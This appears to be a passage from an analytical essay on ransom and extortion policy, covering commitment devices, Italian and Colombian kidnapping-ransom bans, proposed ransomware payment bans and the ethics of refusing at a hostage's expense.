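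Someone must also be willing to impose the penalty. Schelling's example is the peace treaty with Japan, which gave the United States certain claims if Japan later made more generous territorial concessions to another country. When the Soviet Union was reportedly pressing Japan for territory in 1956, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pointedly described this clause at a press conference. Japan could then tell the Soviets that conceding territory to them would also expose it to American claims. But the clause helped Japan only if the United States clearly meant to use it. Similarly, a law against paying ransom protects nobody if kidnappers expect prosecutors to spare a grieving family.

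### Handing over the decision

The bank teller who was threatened with a glass of supposed acid was a poor delegate, because he would have suffered the harm but didn't own the money. A good delegate would lose more by paying than by letting the threat be carried out. Suppose the Countess puts her fortune under a trustee who would lose 10 in fees if he paid a blackmailer and 5 in reputation if the scandal broke. He would refuse even if he were certain that the Baron would publish.

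Schelling gives many everyday examples. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks, and many universities don't let instructors change a grade once it is recorded. A company may require several signatures on a check. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars can't respond when the other side threatens to raise a tariff on something else.

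These arrangements fail if the extorter finds something the delegate does fear. The Baron might discover that the trustee has secrets of his own. A government minister doesn't love a hostage as the family does, but may fear losing an election over the hostage's death. This makes a ministry less reliable than a time lock, as the Reagan administration's trade of arms for hostages suggests. Even a firm delegate doesn't deter a captor who wants publicity. A RAND paper reports that the Islamic State's killings of American hostages reopened the question of whether the US policy of not paying ransom to terrorists works.

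### How much evasion can a ban survive?

Some people will pay whatever the law says. Suppose a share *s* of an extorter's targets can and will pay in secret, while the rest refuse and he carries out his threat against them. He gains C from each payer and loses K on each refuser, so extortion stays profitable as long as

*s*C > (1 − *s*)K.

Equivalently, *s* must be above K/(C + K), the threshold that the Countess's lottery had to stay below. Here the threshold applies to a whole population, and no single person has to randomize.

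| Extorter's cost of carrying out a threat (C = 10) | Secret payers needed for a profit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

A ban that most people ignore could therefore stop the Baron, who ruins himself whenever he exposes someone. But a gang that loses almost nothing by publishing files may stay in business even if only 1% of its targets pay.

That conclusion is too pessimistic in one respect, because the formula leaves out the time and money an extorter spends breaking into a network, whether or not the victim pays. If each attack costs 2 to mount and carrying out the threat costs nothing, the extorter needs 20% of his targets to pay 10 each to break even. A ban that lowers that share to 15% would make the business unprofitable. This is the best argument that a ban could deter ransomware gangs, but the cheaper attacks are, the more victims must comply for the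 ban to work.

Someone who has paid illegally won't report the extortion, so the police learn less and the extorter runs less risk. The extorter can also threaten to reveal the illegal payment. If he can extract another 5 for keeping quiet about it, C rises from 10 to 15. With K at 10, the share of secret payers he needs then falls from 50% to 40%.

A ban that covers only some targets may push attacks onto others. Suppose it covers 300 of 1,000 organizations, and those 300 obey while the other 700 always pay. An extorter who can make 100 attacks a year and can tell the two groups apart will attack only the 700, which raises the risk to each of them from 10% to about 14%. If he can't tell them apart, he collects from only 70 of his 100 victims. That makes every organization a less attractive target, but he will still attack the 300 that can't pay unless he gives up altogether.

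### Italy's frozen assets

Italy tested an asset freeze against kidnapping for ransom, which had become an industry there. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 688 such kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. Gangs from Calabria, presumably belonging to the 'Ndrangheta, the region's mafia, carried out the largest share. They often seized people in the rich north and held them in the mountains of Aspromonte, more than a thousand kilometers away.

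Before 1991, each magistrate decided whether to freeze a family's money. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. They first demanded eight billion lire, then came down to one billion, which his family paid that August. The kidnappers called this a first installment and demanded two billion more. After this payment, the magistrate Vincenzo Calia took over the case and froze the relatives' accounts. On Christmas Eve 1989, he sent armed police in place of a second ransom, and they captured one of the kidnappers. Casella got free at the end of January 1990, after 743 days. The first payment did not free him, so the chance of harm after paying, *q* in the earlier formula, was far from negligible in this case.

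Law 82 of March 1991 made the freeze automatic, covering the assets of the victim and the immediate family. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping and let the Interior Ministry set up a joint police unit for each case, under the magistrate in charge.

Most of the decline in kidnapping came before the law. Italy averaged 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, after which the crime largely disappeared. Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation on its own. The cocaine trade was offering gangs more money at less risk. The police had better methods of identifying kidnappers, and the professional gangs had shrunk to a few families, which made them easier to watch. Parliament took prison privileges away from kidnappers who wouldn't cooperate. At Luino, security forces killed an entire gang of four before it could carry out a planned abduction.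 Television had also turned hostages into a national cause. Casella's mother chained herself up in a Calabrian town square, and the governing parties feared that voters would punish them for failing to protect people.

That fear made the state a doubtful delegate. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991, and that officials kept using intermediaries and secret funds even while the government announced that it had forbidden this. If they are right, the government may have been the most important violator of its own ban. Barbieri and Mete can't document particular payments, because the state isn't expected to release such records. They suggest that the Interior Ministry closed these channels only once the gangs were already giving up kidnapping.

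Families evaded it too. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, cite a kidnap specialist's account of relatives who didn't report the crime or had friends raise the money. They also studied 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In their model, the kidnapper decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or hold out for more and risk discovery. The prospect of a freeze encourages both sides to settle before the police find out. But if the accounts are already frozen, the family has to borrow, and the captivity lasts longer.

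The Sardinian cases after 1991 seem to fit this. Some ended within a few days and the others lasted about 200 days on average, compared with an average of 57 days over the whole period. It also fits that kidnappers held managers and entrepreneurs longer than independent professionals such as doctors, probably because it takes longer to raise cash from a business.

Still, the evidence is thin. Fewer than 20 of the cases came after the law. When Detotto and colleagues adjust for a long-term trend toward longer kidnappings, the cases after 1991 ended about three times as fast as expected, but without that adjustment the law has no clear effect. They also report that the law made "express" kidnappings of four days or less more common, but their estimate of the increase has 47 zeros after the decimal point, which suggests the model had too few cases. And if families hid the quickest kidnappings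 from the police, the records exaggerate how far the crime fell.

Harsher sentences for kidnapping can undermine a policy of refusal. For a kidnapper who threatens to kill, K is mainly the *extra* punishment for murder. If kidnapping already brings a very long sentence, killing the hostage adds little to it, so K is small and the threat is easier to believe. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found this pattern in Italian data from 1960 to 2012. Deaths became more common after Italy raised the sentence for kidnapping, and less common after it raised the penalty for murder. Barbieri and Mete saw no marked trend in the death rate apart from a spike in 1989, so the effect may not have been large. Still, a government that wants families to refuse should keep the sentence for murder well above the sentence for kidnapping.

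Colombia tried a broader ban. Law 40 of 1993 restricted what relatives could do with the family's property and punished people who paid ransoms or helped to arrange them. That November, the Constitutional Court struck down the core of the ban, reasoning that someone who pays to save a life acts out of necessity and that the state can't punish them for it. Kidnappings later rose to more than 3,000 in 2000. But a worsening guerrilla war contributed heavily to the rise, and the ban had lasted less than a year, so Colombia's experience is weak evidence of whether a ban would have worked. It does show that a legislature can't make refusal credible if the courts are likely to excuse people who pay.

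### Banning ransomware payments

Payment bans are easier to enforce on public bodies, which keep accounts and can't borrow a ransom from friends. North Carolina prohibited its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. North Carolina's law also forbids them to communicate with the attackers, so it combines a ban with Schelling's tactic of being unavailable. The wording of these laws matters because attackers can change what they threaten. North Carolina's prohibition refers to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, which seems to leave out a gang that only steals files and threatens to publish them, as Rhysida did in Berlin. Florida's definition includes demands for payment to prevent publication.

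The British government is preparing a national ban on ransom payments. In January 2025, the Home Office consulted on banning payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, creating a "payment prevention regime" for other victims, and making it compulsory to report attacks. On 3 December 2026, the government announced that it would go ahead with the ban, which would cover hospitals, schools, councils and critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) describes the ban as the first of its kind, which is true only if American states are excluded. The ban isn't law yet, but Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will include it in the forthcoming National Security Bill.

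The government weakened the other two measures. Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days, but small ones won't have to report at all. Officials had wanted victims outside the ban to get a license before paying, so that someone who wasn't under threat could have stopped the payment. Those victims will now only have to disclose a payment after making it, which gives the government information but doesn't help anyone refuse.

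Small firms may be the hardest to keep from paying. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the Home Office recognized this problem. Firms that can't afford specialist insurance or recovery experts may go out of business if they refuse, and could face penalties if they pay secretly. A negotiator at the security company Sygnia called a blanket refusal to pay "a privilege that governments can afford". Negotiators also warned that a ban might lead some attackers to make more aggressive or personal threats, and that politically motivated attackers don't want money.

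Banks could make evasion harder. Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* reports concern about the liability of financial institutions that process payments that turn out to be illegal, along with objections to punishing victims a second time. That liability is useful for deterrence because a bank that risks a penalty for letting a ransom through, and loses nothing if a customer's files leak, is close to an ideal delegate. But a bank can't stop a payment it doesn't recognize as a ransom, and a foreign subsidiary may use a different bank.

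Nobody knows yet how much such bans reduce attacks. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the hope that a ban will make public bodies less appealing targets "untested", and notes that many central government departments in Britain already couldn't pay. Counting attacks before and after a ban isn't enough to settle the question. Florida's law, for example, also requires public bodies to report ransomware promptly, so recorded attacks could rise while actual attacks fell. Martin reports that Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents. The new reports should help, but they will miss the small firms with the strongest reasons to pay quietly.

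A gang that attacks any network it can get into may also never check which state its victim is in. A ban would then affect the gang's behavior only by reducing its average takings, and a ban covering a few hundred public bodies hardly reduces them.

### Exemptions for threats to life

A ban on ransom payments is hardest to defend when refusing could kill someone. But if the law lets a hospital pay only when an attack endangers patients, attackers have a reason to lock the intensive care unit's systems instead of the billing system, because only then might they get paid.

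Jewish law has dealt with the same difficulty for centuries. The Mishnah, an early code of rabbinic law, forbids communities to redeem captives for more than their value. Some medieval authorities allowed higher payments for captives in mortal danger. Ramban, a leading rabbi of the period, objected that every captivity is life-threatening, so the exception would cancel the rule. *The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) builds an economic model of this debate. The Colombian court similarly reasoned that kidnapping endangers life, but it drew the opposite conclusion and excused families who pay, which left little of the ban in force.

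The rabbis also disagreed about whether a captive could buy his own freedom with his own money at any price. Dewan shows that the answer depends on the purpose of the cap on ransoms. Private money can be exempt if the cap only protects communal funds, but not if it is meant to discourage kidnappers, since captors don't care who pays and an exemption would make the rich worth kidnapping. Britain's plan is open to the same objection, because most private companies may still pay and attackers can turn to them.

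An exemption could still be worthwhile even if it leads to more attacks. Suppose a hospital loses 100 each time it has to refuse and 10 each time it can pay. Hospitals are better off with the exemption unless it makes attacks on them more than ten times as frequent. But an attacker who knows a hospital may pay to save lives has no reason to ask for only 10. If he asks for 90, the exemption is a mistake once it increases attacks by more than about 11%. An exemption is therefore much safer with a low limit on what the hospital may pay.

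In Dewan's model, a limit on ransoms is also better than a complete ban when captors can sell their captives. Suppose a captive would fetch 20 in a slave market, while losing him would cost his community 100. If the community pays nothing, the captor sells him. If it pays 20, it gets him back, and the captor earns no more than the market would have paid, so the ransom attracts no extra raids. If his family pays 90, the extra 70 encourages more raids. Where captives have no resale value, any ransom is pure gain to the captor, so the best policy in the model is to pay nothing.

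Stolen data can have resale value too, as Rhysida's auction suggests, while a locked system is usually worth nothing to anyone but its owner. But a gang that takes a ransom for stolen files can keep a copy and auction it anyway, whereas a captor who hands over a captive no longer has him to sell. Dewan's reasoning therefore gives less support than it might seem to for capping ransoms for stolen files and banning them for locked systems.

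## May a refuser let other people bear the harm?

When Berlin refused to pay Rhysida, much of the harm fell on the people whose home addresses and payroll records appeared online. So far, the Countess herself has borne the harm of refusing. Suppose instead that the Baron's letters are about her sister. If he publishes them, the sister loses 95 and the Countess loses 5. He still demands 10 from the Countess. If she counts only her own losses, she refuses even if she is certain he will publish, because she would rather lose 5 than 10.

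She can keep to this policy without a time lock or a forfeit because her indifference makes the refusal credible. A bank that loses nothing when a customer's files leak can refuse credibly for the same reason. But her indifference also makes the refusal hard to justify, since she ends up 5 better off by letting her sister lose 95. A company that won't pay to keep its customers' stolen files private may be in the same position.

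The sister can still gain from the policy, because a Baron who foresees the refusal leaves both women alone. A Countess who loved her sister would attract the threat. The moral difficulty arises when the Baron makes the threat anyway.

People are much more willing to refuse a ransom when the hostage is a stranger. In *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal*, the British think tank RUSI reports surveys it ran with the pollster YouGov in six Western countries in March 2020. In Britain, 58% opposed the government paying Islamist terrorists to free a British hostage, and only 11% supported it. But in every country, far more people said they would pay to free a relative than said they wouldn't. Hearing that the payment would be illegal reduced the share who said they would pay by only about 5 to 15 percentage points.

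### Does refusal save lives?

The philosopher Peter Singer argues in the World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) that every government should refuse to pay terrorists, because a ransom gives militants a reason to capture somebody else and money to buy weapons. Singer cites an estimate that terrorist groups had received $125 million in ransoms over six years. France had reportedly paid the most, including $40 million for four citizens captured in Mali.

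Some hostages died because their governments refused to pay. When Singer wrote, the Islamic State had released 15 hostages, including citizens of Italy, France and Spain, whose governments were willing to pay or to help others pay. The hostages it had beheaded were American and British, and their governments had refused. Singer still thinks that paying leads to more deaths overall. He quotes the American general John Allen, who said that one must also count the Americans whom militants never seized because they expected no ransom. That is a fair point, but nobody can count those people.

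Rising ransoms give a little indirect evidence that payments encourage captors. According to a speech at Chatham House, the average ransom per hostage paid to al-Qaeda's North African branch rose from $4.5 million in 2010 to $5.4 million in 2011. This increase doesn't show how many kidnappings a refusal would have prevented.

As an invented example, suppose a country has ten kidnappings a year when its government pays ransoms, and captors kill 5% of the hostages. If the government refuses to pay, there are only two kidnappings a year, but captors kill 40% of the hostages.

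| | Government pays | Government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnappings a year | 10 | 2 |
| Share of hostages killed | 5% | 40% |
| Deaths a year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hostages who survive | 9.5 | 1.2 |

Refusal deters 80% of kidnappings but still leads to more deaths, because each hostage is eight times as likely to die. Kidnappings would have to fall by more than seven-eighths, to below 1.25 a year, before refusal saved lives. A government that reports only the fall in kidnappings hasn't shown that its policy protects its citizens.

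The table leaves out what captors do with the money. Refusal leads to 0.3 more deaths a year and withholds ten ransoms, so the two policies lead to the same number of deaths if every 33 ransoms pay for attacks that kill one additional person. At the 2011 average ransom, that is one death for every $180 million. Terrorists could easily do more damage than that with the money, so Singer's argument about weapons may be stronger than his argument about incentives. But the weapons argument depends on the group being unable to raise the money elsewhere.

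The argument about weapons applies poorly to other extorters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Paying Ransom on Ransomware Should be Illegal* argues that a hospital that pays will lead attackers to strike many more hospitals, but concedes that the money probably doesn't feed terrorism or other serious crime. So the case for letting current patients suffer depends almost entirely on how many future attacks refusal prevents.

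### Would everyone have agreed in advance?

One way to justify refusing at a hostage's expense is to ask whether she would have accepted the policy beforehand. If all citizens run the same risk of kidnapping, and refusal lowers that risk, each has a reason to accept the policy before anyone knows who will be kidnapped. The hostage then can't complain that her government sacrificed her for others, because she had the same chance of benefiting as they did.

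Equal risk makes the comparison fair, but which policy citizens would choose depends on how bad they think captivity is compared with death. With the numbers in the table, citizens who cared only about staying alive would choose a government that pays. But most people would also want to avoid months in captivity. If they think surviving a kidnapping is more than about 4% as bad as being killed, they would choose refusal, because the ordeals of the eight extra survivors under a paying government outweigh the 0.3 extra deaths under refusal.

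In practice, the risks are far from equal. Journalists and aid workers in war zones face most of the risk of being kidnapped by terrorists, while someone who never leaves home can support refusal with almost no risk to themselves. The British majority in the YouGov survey therefore can't consent on the hostages' behalf. Its answers about relatives also suggest that many respondents would reject the policy if they expected to need an exception.

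Some people who bear the harm don't belong to the group that chooses the policy. When President Lukashenko of Belarus engineered a migrant crisis on the Polish border, the people suffering there weren't Polish citizens. Howdle suggests that Poland could be justified in refusing this "moral blackmail" if giving in would lead to more such crises and more suffering in total, but adds that this is far from obvious. Even if Poland would be justified, the migrants had no say in its policy.

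Agreement in advance is also usually hypothetical. If a hostage *would* have agreed to the policy, that is a reason to think it was fair, but she didn't actually agree to it. Governments could get real consent from some people, for example by telling diplomats before a posting that nobody will ransom them. A company could tell customers that it never pays data thieves, although few would read the notice. Berlin's residents couldn't have opted out of such a policy even if they had been told about it.

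Even real consent might not justify refusing to pay once the kidnappers have taken a hostage. Parfit doubted that a man should die for a coconut merely because his disposition had served him well in the past, and it seems even harder to justify demanding that someone else die for such a reason.

### Is the threatener alone responsible?

A refuser may reply that the kidnapper, not the government, kills the hostage. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known defense of this distinction in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, a traveler named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

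A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on overall happiness, thinks Jim should obviously shoot. Williams objects to the word "obviously". He traces the utilitarian's confidence to a doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. The doctrine leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own acts. It also makes what Jim must do depend on Pedro's plans, even if that violates the convictions on which Jim has built his life. Williams calls this an attack on Jim's integrity. He adds that if Jim refuses and the captain tells him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying.

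A kidnapper who blames the family for not paying is lying in the same way. But Williams's argument supports refusing ransoms less than it seems to. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and denies only that adding up the consequences is enough to show it. Jim is also reluctant because the captain wants him to kill someone, whereas few people have a similarly deep commitment to not handing over money. The argument from integrity is much stronger when the extorter demands that the target do something terrible, such as betray a friend.

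The claim that only the kidnapper is responsible for a hostage's death can also be used to defend paying. If so, only future kidnappers are responsible for their victims, and a mother who pays for her son can deny responsibility for them. Singer's argument requires her to take responsibility for what other people will do later. Someone who refuses to pay can't easily use both arguments, except by pointing out that a ransom helps to arm the killers, while a refusal gives them nothing.

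American courts have faced a version of this question in lawsuits by bystanders. In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court* (1997), a robber put a gun to a customer's back and demanded the money in the cash register. The clerk said she would have to fetch a key. The robber threatened to shoot, the customer screamed at the clerk to open the drawer, and the clerk opened it. The customer later sued the company over the delay.

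The Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that a shop has no duty to obey a robber in order to protect its customers. It reasoned that such a duty would encourage robbers to take hostages, and that compliance does not guarantee a hostage's safety. It relied partly on an Illinois case in which a teller refused a robber's demand and the robber shot the hostage. The Illinois court admitted that its ruling might seem "harsh and unjust" to that victim but said it was protecting future customers.

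Justice Mosk borrowed the phrase for his dissent, objecting that a shop could now put any sum, however trivial, ahead of any number of lives. He also pointed out that the majority called robbers unpredictable while expecting them to respond to a rule of negligence law. Justice Kennard, also dissenting, would have let a jury decide whether the clerk had acted reasonably. Her approach would protect customers better in a single case, but a robber might then expect a nervous shopkeeper to pay.

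Volokh's *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands* (2022) defends a general right like the one the majority recognized. Suppose arsonists threaten an abortion clinic and its frightened neighbors sue to make it move. If the neighbors win, the court has helped enforce the arsonists' demand. Volokh argues that making a business move because it attracts rats gives rats no incentive to infest other businesses, but making a clinic move because of arson threats gives arsonists an incentive to make more threats. He also thinks people have an interest in not being dominated by criminals, even when their defiance puts bystanders at some risk.

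A legal right to refuse doesn't show that refusing is morally right. In the two examples, if the targets gave in, the clinic would lose its premises and perhaps its work, while the restaurant would lose the money in its till. Volokh considers whether the right should end where defiance is unreasonable. The law on ransoms is also unsettled, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands* reports that there seem to be no cases on whether an employer must pay to free a kidnapped employee.

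### The hostage and the next victim

Critics of refusal often say that it uses the hostage to send a message. Hot Air's *Why the United States should never pay a ransom* (2014) quotes the journalist James Traub, who reports the view that it is wrong to weigh a captive's life against something as abstract as showing that kidnapping doesn't pay. Traub writes that the consequences of giving in are "remote and hypothetical", but the life is "terribly real".

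The charge is only partly fair. A Baron who ruins one target to frighten the others needs the harm to happen, whereas a refusing government's policy would work just as well if the hostage escaped. Still, the government gains credibility by holding firm when a life is at stake, and the hostage bears the harm without having chosen to.

Traub's remark also raises whether it matters that we know who the hostage is. Singer thinks it doesn't. He attributes the urge to pay to the "Rule of Rescue", people's readiness to spend almost anything to save a trapped miner while neglecting road safety measures that would save more lives. He calls this a fact about psychology that has no moral authority. The people whom terrorists will use the ransom money to kill also have names and families, although nobody knows yet who they are.

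MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?* argues that refusing to rescue a particular person because it costs too much openly puts a price on a life, and so damages respect for human life more than a decision about railway crossings does. But the article accepts that ransoms are a special case, because those who refuse to pay do so to protect other lives, whereas a country that declines to rescue a sailor only saves money.

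The size of each person's risk may matter more than whether we know her name. For the hostage in the table, her government's refusal raises her chance of death from 5% to 40%. If a million citizens share the benefit, the refusal lowers each one's yearly chance of kidnapping by eight in a million. Someone who thinks a large loss to one person can outweigh many tiny gains to others will want to pay the ransom, while someone who adds up the expected deaths will compare only the totals. Williams left open how much it matters that the people in danger are "actual, and there", but he thought philosophers were too quick to dismiss this fact.

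Some people also owe the hostage more than they owe strangers. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* argues that a parent who could save a child for a modest ransom must surely pay, even if this encourages other kidnappers. It adds that a state has a similar duty of care to its citizens and should therefore pay unless there is a good reason not to, such as an enormous price, no real prospect of a release, or a hostage who ignored official warnings. The duty is stronger if the state sent the hostage into danger.

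The comparison with a parent is weakest for governments, where the policy matters most. A parent with one child in danger has no duty to the next victim's family, but a government owes the next victim the same care if she is also a citizen. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly after the Red Army Faction kidnapped the business leader Hanns Martin Schleyer and demanded the release of eleven prisoners. Schleyer's son asked the court to order the government to comply. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977*, the court held that the state must protect every human life but also has a duty to its citizens as a group. It declined to order an exchange, and the kidnappers killed Schleyer within days.

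The judges' main reason was that if the constitution dictated the state's response, terrorists could predict it, and the state could no longer protect anyone. This is a good argument against a duty to concede but a poor one against a fixed policy of refusal, because such a policy deters kidnappers only if they can predict it.

Perhaps families may pay ransoms even if governments may not. In their RUSI article, Tom Keatinge and Joel Rogers de Waal suggest that governments consider something like this. They describe how the United States, after the Islamic State's murders, kept its ban on government ransoms but left families room to pay. This policy respects the difference between a parent's duties and a state's, but a captor who can collect from the family doesn't care that the government has refused.

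Another suggestion is to pay and deny it. According to a reply in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Simon Critchley prefers this to letting hostages die. Britain negotiated in secret with Northern Irish militants while publicly ruling it out, according to The Conversation's article. But the policy is supposed to deter kidnappers, and they always know who has paid them.

### Adopting a policy that it would be wrong to carry out

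A government might decide it would be wrong to let a hostage die and still want kidnappers to believe it would do so. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examines the same conflict in nuclear strategy. He imagines a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people.

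Most philosophers have accepted what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans a murder is no better even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka argues that the principle fails for deterrence. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention affects other people's conduct directly, and if it succeeds, the retaliation never happens. He assumes that when enough harm and injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong.

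This would let a government resolve to refuse even when it thinks actually refusing would be wrong, if the resolution is very likely to prevent the kidnapping. The ransom policy in the table doesn't meet that condition, because two kidnappings a year still happen under it and the government has to refuse each time. The government can't defend the policy by saying that it will almost never have to refuse, so it must defend the refusals themselves.

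Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't sincerely intend to carry out the threat, because it sees that there would be conclusive reasons not to. To protect others, such an agent might have to make itself morally worse, perhaps through re-education that changes its values. It could also hand control to a machine, or to people known to be eager to punish. An agent that is already partly corrupt might even do wrong by reforming. For example, if a minister's coldness toward hostages has kept kidnappers away, becoming kinder may make the country less safe.

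An automatic rule such as Italy's asset freeze removes the need for ministers cold enough to refuse, but the legislators who pass it know that it will sometimes apply where refusing is wrong. On Kavka's view, a hostage's family might have no complaint about the government adopting the policy and still be right to condemn the government for carrying it out. David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*. Gauthier wouldn't have separated the policy from the act in this way.

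### When the harm becomes very large

The assumption that lets Kavka's nation form its intention also counts against refusing every threat. In a footnote, Kavka credits Donald Regan with the case of a villain who will kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. Kavka's assumption implies that the good man should give in.

One needn't be a utilitarian to agree. Williams rejects utilitarianism, but he finds it hard to believe that any kind of act is right *whatever* the consequences. He says that however we describe the act in advance, we can always think of a situation so awful that it would be right to do something else.

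When prediction is imperfect, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive threats less than C/H times as often as payers do, so the case for refusal weakens quickly as the threatened harm grows. Suppose the demand is to free a prisoner who would go on to kill 10 people, and the threat is to destroy a city of a million. Refusal saves lives only if a government known to refuse would receive such threats less than one hundred-thousandth as often as one known to concede. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify confidence that refusal deters threats so well.

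A defender of the absolute rule can answer that extorters would learn from any exception how much harm to threaten. If a government gives in once 1,000 lives are at stake, a group with 200 hostages has a reason to seize 800 more. But very few groups could do this, and the government would still refuse all the others. The exception also has to depend on whether the extorter can carry out the threat, or anyone could qualify by claiming to have a bomb.

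The German judges' point about prediction applies better to this case than to Schleyer's. A government can announce that it refuses ransom demands but keep secret how much harm would make it stop refusing. Kidnappers of one or two people can then expect a refusal, while a group that hopes to exceed the limit doesn't know how many hostages it would need.

Officials would still have to think about where the limit lies, and Williams saw a danger in that. People who get used to comparing extreme cases may start to see ordinary cases as differing only in degree, and end up judging everything by its consequences. Officials could then extend an exception meant for saving a city to saving an airliner, and eventually to saving a single hostage whose family is on television.
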